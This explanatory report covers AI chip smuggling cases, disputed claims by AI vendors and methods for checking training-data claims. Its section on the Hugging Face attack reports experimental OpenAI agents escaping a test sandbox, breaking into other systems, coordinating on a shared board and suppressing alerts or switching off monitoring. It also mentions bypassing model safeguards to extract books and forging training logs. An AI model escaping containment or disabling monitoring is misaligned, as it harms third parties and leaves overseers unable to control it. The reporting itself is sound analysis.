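In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, along with the company's sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. It also alleges that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in spring 2025.

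Prosecutors also allege that the group staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, to fool the manufacturer's compliance team after the real machines had gone to China. After an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, the group allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. According to prosecutors, surveillance cameras recorded the contractor and a broker in the warehouse using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

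The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The charges against the other two defendants are still unproven. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

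Press reports quoted by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's staff found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips could by itself have had an innocent explanation, but on December 8, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

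Most of the other cases are also still allegations. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and ship them to China through Thailand. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge export documents, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)). In October, American prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. A smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, has led to a plea deal. Citing that deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

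### What could replace the paper?

**Serial-number records.** Grunewald and Fist propose that companies report to BIS within a month whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad. BIS would keep the reports in a database so it could ask the last recorded owner where the chips are. They argue that BIS could do this under its existing powers, but it remains a proposal. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shippers and digital waybills. Both ideas would make a chain of sales easier to follow, but each entry would still be somebody's declaration, and a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove which chip the sticker is attached to.

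A second visit some months later would have exposed the Malaysian shell company, but BIS lacks the staff to make repeat visits widely. In 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers abroad, plus one analyst and two agents who travelled from the United States. Congress has since paid for more staff. The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many risky shipments it should check, but BIS refused, arguing that a target would encourage rushed inspections.

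Another problem is that BIS's procedures call for telling the foreign government, the company or both before a check, which gives a smuggler time to arrange the warehouse. Surprise visits would be better, but American officers have no right to enter a foreign data centre, and Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate in China.

**Location checks built into chips.** A trusted server sends a signal, or "ping", to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round-trip time t sets a maximum distance:

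distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The method requires a secret key inside the chip, or another computer could reply in its place. A disconnected chip sends no reply, which might mean smuggling or a broken cable, but the exporter would still know which customer to ask.

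The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

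The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that bill on December 3. Even if the chip bill passes, it may not require pings. The Commerce Department could choose inspections or company attestations instead, and attestations would replace one declaration with another. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the House committee's text asks only for "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. The dummy servers, if the allegation is true, show why the lack of random or short-notice audits matters.

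### Promises and present facts

One good inspection can establish whether a declaration about a present fact is true, but for a promise about later conduct, it can show only that the buyer has kept the promise so far. The person who signs a declaration may also not know whether it is true. If prosecutors are right about Super Micro, an employee who approved the export paperwork could have believed it was accurate, because senior colleagues had arranged the deception.

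AI vendors make both kinds of statement. A claim that a filter is running today is about a present fact. An assurance that business customers don't use a model for forbidden purposes is much closer to an end-use statement, and the executive who signs it relies on what those customers say.

### What anyone has counted

The available counts of checks, chips and dollars don't show what share of end-use statements were false, because a single statement can cover two chips or two thousand.

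| Count | Out of | Who found it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified checks | 676 checks, mainly about Russia and Belarus | BIS officers | Official ratings after targeted visits |
| 23 checks that never took place | 642 selected shipments to China and Hong Kong | Commerce Department's inspector general | Audit finding |
| About 50,000 chips not found on site | At least 136,000 that Megaspeed imported | Journalists, using Nvidia's site counts | Reported gap; diversion alleged |
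| At least $510 million of servers sent to China | About $2.5 billion that one company bought | American investigators | Alleged; one conspirator has pleaded guilty |
| About 282,000 H100 equivalents | An estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled | Epoch AI, from indictments and press reports | Mostly allegations |

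## Which disputed or false claims by AI vendors have come to light?

Courts have ruled on very few claims by AI vendors, because most accused companies settle without admitting anything. The cases below start with a guilty plea, which leaves no doubt that a claim was false, and end with accusations that no court has yet examined.

### Guilty pleas and settlements

Kubient, a small advertising technology company, told investors before its 2020 stock market listing that its AI tool had found fraud in a customer's advertising data. The tool had never scanned the data, and the chief executive, Paul Roberts, had employees produce fake reports. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024, which established that he knew the claim was false. He was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

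The SEC has settled several milder cases over invented or exaggerated claims about AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, advertised that it fed clients' own data into its AI predictions. When SEC examiners asked about this in 2021, Delphia conceded that it had not used the data, but according to the SEC it kept making similar claims. It paid $225,000 in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Presto Automation said its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

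In April 2025, prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when overseas workers completed almost all of them by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for Nate. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on the manual work in 2022.

Cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, often establish less about whether a claim was false. American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can act against a claim that merely lacks evidence. Its complaints often call claims false, misleading or unsubstantiated without specifying which.

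IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC's December 2024 complaint alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company had used software to make variants of those images. The FTC also cited tests by NIST, a federal standards agency, in which the software's error rates differed between groups. Anyone could have checked the bias claim against NIST's results, but the FTC almost certainly got the number of people in the training data from the company's own records. IntelliVision accepted an order restricting such claims without admitting the allegations.

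Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted for the case against IntelliVision but declined to endorse the idea that software is biased whenever its error rates differ between groups. IntelliVision had never defined "bias", so Ferguson thought it had to be able to support its claims about bias as customers would understand the word.

Workado advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC said in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose writing. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time on an even mix of human and AI text. Workado had said that it trained the tool on a wide range of text, including blog posts, but according to the FTC it had used only academic writing. The 98 percent figure may have been closer to the truth for academic writing. Workado settled without admitting the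 FTC's allegations.

In 2022, a student got a seven-inch knife past an AI-based weapons scanner sold by Evolv and stabbed another student at a New York high school. The FTC later alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what its scanners could detect, and the 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

The least clearly false claim came from Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never invented something dangerous. Texas's attorney general said in September 2024 that the company's figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied this and settled with the state without paying a fine, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

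A rate that low is hard to prove or disprove. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. The chance of finding no severe errors in 300,000 summaries is then

(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 5%

A reviewer would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that their rate was lower than advertised. The result would also depend on which errors the reviewer counted as severe.

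### When the company wrote the rule

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. The first public accusation under the law came within weeks of it taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety rules. The framework calls for extra safeguards against such a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

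OpenAI's defence was that it did not need them. It said that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that came out with the model. If the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on two separate questions:

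| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading of the framework | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading | No breach | Breach |

The first question is whether the rule's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. A clarification published when the company needed it is weak evidence of what the rule meant earlier. Drafts of the framework, or records of how staff had applied the rule to other models, would be better evidence, but OpenAI holds those.

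The second question is how to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found none in the model, but it has also said that it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even a judge who accepted OpenAI's reading would have to rule on an ability that OpenAI can only estimate.

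To show that OpenAI had also made a false statement about its compliance, the state would have to overcome SB 53's exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith. That is much harder when the rule is ambiguous, because a company could plausibly have believed it was complying. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

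Older promises have also been disputed. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that, over four years, it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling very advanced AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the research team never received anything close to that. OpenAI had dissolved the team by then, but the four years had not ended, and the pledge set no schedule for providing the computing power. In 2025, a group of 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise to report on safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before any safety documentation. Google had called the early version experimental and said that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute depends on whether a publicly available experimental version counts as a release.

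### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious accusation against an AI vendor so far concerns OpenAI's assurances about how it tests models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models ran as agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Some of these agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

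Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's filing, adds that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that the attack involved about 17,600 separate actions.

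OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that the plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public with several assurances. The table lists each assurance with the alleged facts most directly relevant to it.

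| Assurance, as California describes it | Alleged facts against it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models breaking out and doing damage | Agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face and others; OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
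| It monitored its models robustly | It did not build the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for; it reported in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed the safeguards of its public models while training and experimenting |

The evidence against the claim of constant oversight looks strongest. Staff who were constantly watching the tests should have noticed hundreds of agents attacking another company for more than two days. But according to California, OpenAI says it learned of the problem from the victim, Hugging Face.

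A broken sandbox is weaker evidence of a false statement. It proves that the sandbox was not secure enough, but OpenAI may have tested it carefully and sincerely believed it was secure. The alleged warning signs matter more, because assurances that OpenAI repeated after seeing them would be harder to excuse. The October discovery about monitoring doesn't by itself show what OpenAI knew when it gave its earlier assurances. Removing safeguards for experiments could be consistent with the last assurance, since researchers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. "Appropriate" might then mean strong containment instead of refusals, and whether the assurance was false would again depend on the sandbox.

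California also alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government health databases. In another incident, OpenAI's agents allegedly gained administrator access to the company's own critical systems.

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted 80-odd losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap would make a public statement false only if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full list, and some of the others may have been trivial. California says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, so outsiders can't judge. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

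### Why California did not sue under SB 53

The suit was brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the front page of the complaint does not list SB 53. According to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later.

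SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California says OpenAI didn't, so it is a little surprising that the law didn't apply. This may be because the duty concerns catastrophic risk, and the break-in at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold for that. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

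The Unfair Competition Law is older and much broader than SB 53. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof of intent. Vague wording would probably help OpenAI less here than under SB 53, since the court would ask how an ordinary reader understood "constant oversight". The law also covers practices that break other laws, so a plaintiff can in principle base a claim on a violation of SB 53.

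California could win the nuisance claim by showing that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, without proving that any statement was false. A win on that claim alone would not establish whether the assurances were false.

California is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Ten misleading statements by two defendants would come to $50,000, but if the judge counted each of a million readers separately, one statement by one defendant would come to $2.5 billion.

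OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI has since published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give some support to Pusateri's point about other labs. But the statement mostly concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, and other labs' failures would not make OpenAI's earlier assurances true.

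The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are seeking answers about the attack. It says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, whereas California describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. The difference matters because many AI safety commitments apply only at release.

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, Boone reports. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, also names the chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a later suit by Texas, which alleges that the chatbot often gives harmful advice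 and is addictive to children. These allegations also remain unproven.

### What happened when people checked many companies

One of the few attempts to check compliance with an AI law across many organisations took place in New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The duty falls on the employer, though a vendor usually supplies the tool.

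For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

This doesn't mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools at all. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to their tool, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers make that decision themselves, and outsiders can't see how. An employer that publishes nothing also hasn't made a false statement.

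In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how well the city was enforcing the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Although these instances were not confirmed, and one company could account for several, the gap suggests that the city's low count had more to do with its review than with employers' behaviour.

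The city received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to report a problem to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. Few applicants would have known to complain anyway, since those rejected by software may never learn that it existed.

For the largest AI developers, the nearest equivalent is a scorecard in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which graded 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had published. The average score was 53 percent overall but 17 percent on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where 11 companies scored zero.

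A company scored zero on this scale if the researchers found no public evidence, so one with excellent security that it doesn't discuss publicly would also score zero. A company can also raise its score by publishing a claim, whether or not the claim is true. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and California now alleges that some of OpenAI's published assurances were misleading.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

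| Case | How it surfaced | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Kubient | Criminal and SEC investigations | False and known to be false; guilty plea |
| Delphia | SEC examination | The firm conceded the main fact to examiners, then settled without admission |
| IntelliVision | FTC investigation, with NIST's tests | Settled without admission |
| Workado | Independent accuracy test | Settled without admission |
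| Evolv | A stabbing at a school that used its scanner | Settled without admission |
| Pieces | Texas investigation | Settled; the company denies the claim was inaccurate |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Insiders speaking to a journalist | Reported; no official finding |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Watchdog comparing published documents | Disputed; depends on the framework's wording |
| OpenAI's testing assurances | The victim noticed the attack | Alleged in a pending suit |

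By a strict standard, this table contains one proven falsehood, or two if Delphia's concession is included. Counting every settlement and accusation gives nine. Neither count can be turned into a rate, because nobody has counted how many factual claims AI vendors have made, and IntelliVision alone made several in its advertising.

The cases also over-represent claims that outsiders could check. A buyer can test a text detector in an afternoon, and a school notices when a knife gets through a scanner. Outsiders get no such evidence when a claim about training data or internal monitoring is false. California's case became public only because the alleged lapse in monitoring ended in an attack on another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the same assurances could have been just as false, and no one outside would have had reason to doubt them.

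The cases also can't be used to compare companies. OpenAI appears three times in the table, but it is one of the most closely watched AI companies and publishes unusually detailed commitments that critics can hold it to. A vendor that made no specific commitments would not appear in the table.

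## Can claims about training data be checked?

A developer can support the claim "we trained on Wikipedia" with evidence about Wikipedia alone. The claim "we did not train on pirated books" is harder to confirm because it covers every document the developer used. Confirming it requires a complete record of the training data and a reason to think the record is complete. Refuting it is much easier, because it only requires showing that one pirated book was in the training data.

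The training-data summaries that California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require can contain both kinds of claim. For instance, a developer that says in its AB 2013 summary that its datasets include no copyrighted material is making a claim about every document in them.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on models becoming better at predicting the texts they train on.

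A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The tester runs a document through the model and scores it by how well the model predicted its tokens on average. To set a threshold, the tester scores documents that the developer certainly did not use in training and picks a value that only a small share of them, say 1 percent, exceed. That share is the false-positive rate. The tester then flags every document that scores above the threshold as "used".

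Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles that the developer never used and 20 that it did. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the test would wrongly flag about 100 of the unused articles. Even if it also caught all 20 used articles, about five in six flags would be wrong.

Some documents are also easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Almost any model will predict the text of a standard software licence well, while an odd poem will be hard to predict even for a model that trained on it.

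### Near chance in 2024

Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Several methods published around 2024 had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models.

Those results depended on how the researchers had collected their documents. One popular test set took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as "used" and articles from the start of 2023 onwards as "unused". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words alone, without using a language model. It recognised 94.7 percent of the older articles while mislabelling 5 percent of the newer ones, far better than the best membership test on the same set. The published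 methods had probably been detecting an article's age more than its use in training. In studies from 2024 that removed such differences, most methods performed barely better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing documents a model had already been trained on with documents due later in its training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the two groups should be similar. They tested six published methods this way on open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

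### What stronger tests achieved

A tester can separate "easy to predict" from "seen in training" by comparing the model with reference models, similar models trained without the document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to 1 billion parameters. This beat guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, in which the model sees each document once and the amount of data is matched to the model's size. Of the 1,000 documents that the test flagged most confidently for one model, 287 had not been in the training data. (Half of all the candidates had been, so random flagging would have been wrong about 500 times.)

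The cleanest experiment so far used OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the data. The institute's own run served as the comparison, since it used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

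No real accuser has such a twin. Even with it, the test detected only 3.8 percent of the documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At those rates, the publisher would, on average, correctly flag fewer than one of the 20 used articles and wrongly flag 100 others.

Banaei and colleagues improved on this by setting a separate threshold for each type of document. The test then caught 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, but still only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Repeated exposure helped much more, raising the detection rate for papers from 6 percent after one exposure to 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight, though the last two figures are each based on only about 100 pairs.

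### Testing a whole collection

A publisher may only need to show that the developer used its archive, without proving the use of any particular article. Small signals add up across documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect training four times out of five, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. When they replaced the twin model with an earlier published version of the model, a comparison anyone can make, they needed 87 pairs.

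This is much more promising than testing single documents, but the publisher must have unused documents that closely match the suspect ones. Training on some scientific papers also made the model better at predicting papers that weren't in its training data. That general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper. A publisher that compared its archive with a different kind of text could therefore mistake the model's familiarity with the subject for evidence that it was trained on the archive, and adding more documents wouldn't fix the error.

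Well-matched comparison texts are hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes an experiment on one author's blog posts on similar topics. The researchers split the posts at random and trained a model on one part. A standard collection-level test still wrongly identified posts the model had never seen as training data.

False accusations become more likely when many data owners test the same model. If 1,000 owners each run a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about ten will get a positive result even if the developer used none of their data, and a court may hear only from those ten. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated images and video, cites evidence that a method that looked reliable for one claimant produced false claims when many owners tested the same model.

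### Can anyone know the false-positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To accuse a developer fairly, the tester must know how often the test would flag the document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate means retraining the model without the document, probably many times. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and they could rarely afford it anyway. Measuring how often the test flags other documents doesn't establish the rate for this one.

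They use *Harry Potter* as an example. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A tester might compare how well a model predicts the real text and a version with the other name. The model would almost certainly do better on the real text, even if its developer had removed every passage of the books from the training data, because the web has many reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that it was trained on the book.

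The argument is convincing for closed models but weaker for open ones. Banaei and colleagues also tried a reference model that the institute had trained on the original data in a different order, and it kept 92 percent of the twin's advantage over chance. If a developer publishes its data and method, an outsider with enough computing power could therefore build a good reference model, but there would be much less left to infer. The method would be more useful to an auditor with confidential access to the data who could pay for more training.

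A developer could also challenge the test in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble items that were. The developer's lawyers could demonstrate this to a jury.

### Getting the text back out

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence from outside the company, including a model that reproduces a long passage word for word. A page of a novel has an enormous number of plausible continuations, so a model that had never seen the page would have a negligible chance of producing the right one. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because the continuation is obvious.

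Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four commercial models in 2025. When they asked for a continuation of the first *Harry Potter* novel, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the book almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. After the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent. That book is an extreme case, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less.

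Extraction can therefore refute a denial, but it doesn't show where the developer got the text. The copy could have come from a pirate site, a licensed collection or many long quotations on other websites.

Failing to extract a document from a model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training documents that their membership test had identified most confidently. They calculated that a tester would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest one.

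### Planting markers in advance

Owners can make their documents easier to detect before publishing them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers. The publisher later measures how well the model predicts the true number and ranks it among the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, its rank is pure chance, so

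false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ 1,000,000,000

where k is the lowest rank that the publisher will accept as proof. If the true number ranks in the top 1,000, the odds of a false accusation are at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need a reference model, because its own random choice supplies the comparison. The number must also be meaningless, so that nobody writes about it and spreads it to other pages.

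Markers don't help with books already in circulation, and a developer may strip out odd strings when cleaning its data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that human readers and automated scanners can't detect. The paper reports an AUC above 0.86 even when the marked text is fully paraphrased.

Watermarks spread the signal through the whole text. The owner uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into two lists and favours words from one of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that detected the trace in a model when 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. Almost no single owner supplies 5 percent of a large model's original training data, but one might supply that much of a small dataset for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) demonstrates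 detection at that stage, with a proven limit on the false-positive rate.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a way to detect much smaller amounts of training data. The owner makes several watermarked rewrites of a document, publishes one and keeps the others private, then checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the public version. The paper applies the method to sets of test questions that each made up less than 0.001 percent of the training data. The method raised no false alarms on models that had not seen those sets.

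A developer may have trained on a document even if the model shows no trace of its marker, because a single exposure can leave too little to detect. Like extraction, markers can therefore show that a developer's denial is false but not that it is true.

### Re-running parts of the training

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its denial has to let them inspect its records. Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning in 2021 as a way for a developer to show that it had trained a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training, and logs the data it used between them. A verifier picks some neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the saved version. The two should match closely but not perfectly, because hardware introduces small random differences.

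Other researchers soon found ways to fake the training record. A developer could choose a supposedly random starting point that was already close to the finished model, or design and reorder the data so that each step moved the model in the desired direction. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could falsely claim not to have trained on a document and forge a log that appears to prove it.

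Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a stricter scheme called proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. It must also derive the starting point and the order of the data from a number called the seed:

seed = H( H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(last document), r )

H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short, unpredictable fingerprint, and r is a random number that the developer chooses. Changing one comma in one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. A dishonest developer can't tailor the data to the order, because the order isn't known until the data is final.

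Models predict data unusually well just after training on it, and the verifier then tests for this effect. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier samples 1 percent of the listed data and checks whether the model's predictions on that sample improved during that segment. These new tests use about 1.3 percent as much computing power as the original training. Re-running suspicious segments takes more.

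Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating on a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters:

- **Gluing** joins the records of two separate training runs to hide what the developer used in part of the second one. The model jumps abruptly at the join and shows no memory of the data listed before it.
- **Interpolation** disguises that jump with invented checkpoints in between. These fail the memory test because no training produced them.
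- **Subtraction** lists data that the developer never used. The model's predictions don't improve on the missing documents, and a re-run can confirm the mismatch.
- **Addition** leaves out data that the developer did use. The memory test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Re-running the right segment exposed an addition of just 5 percent, when the extra data was of a different kind.

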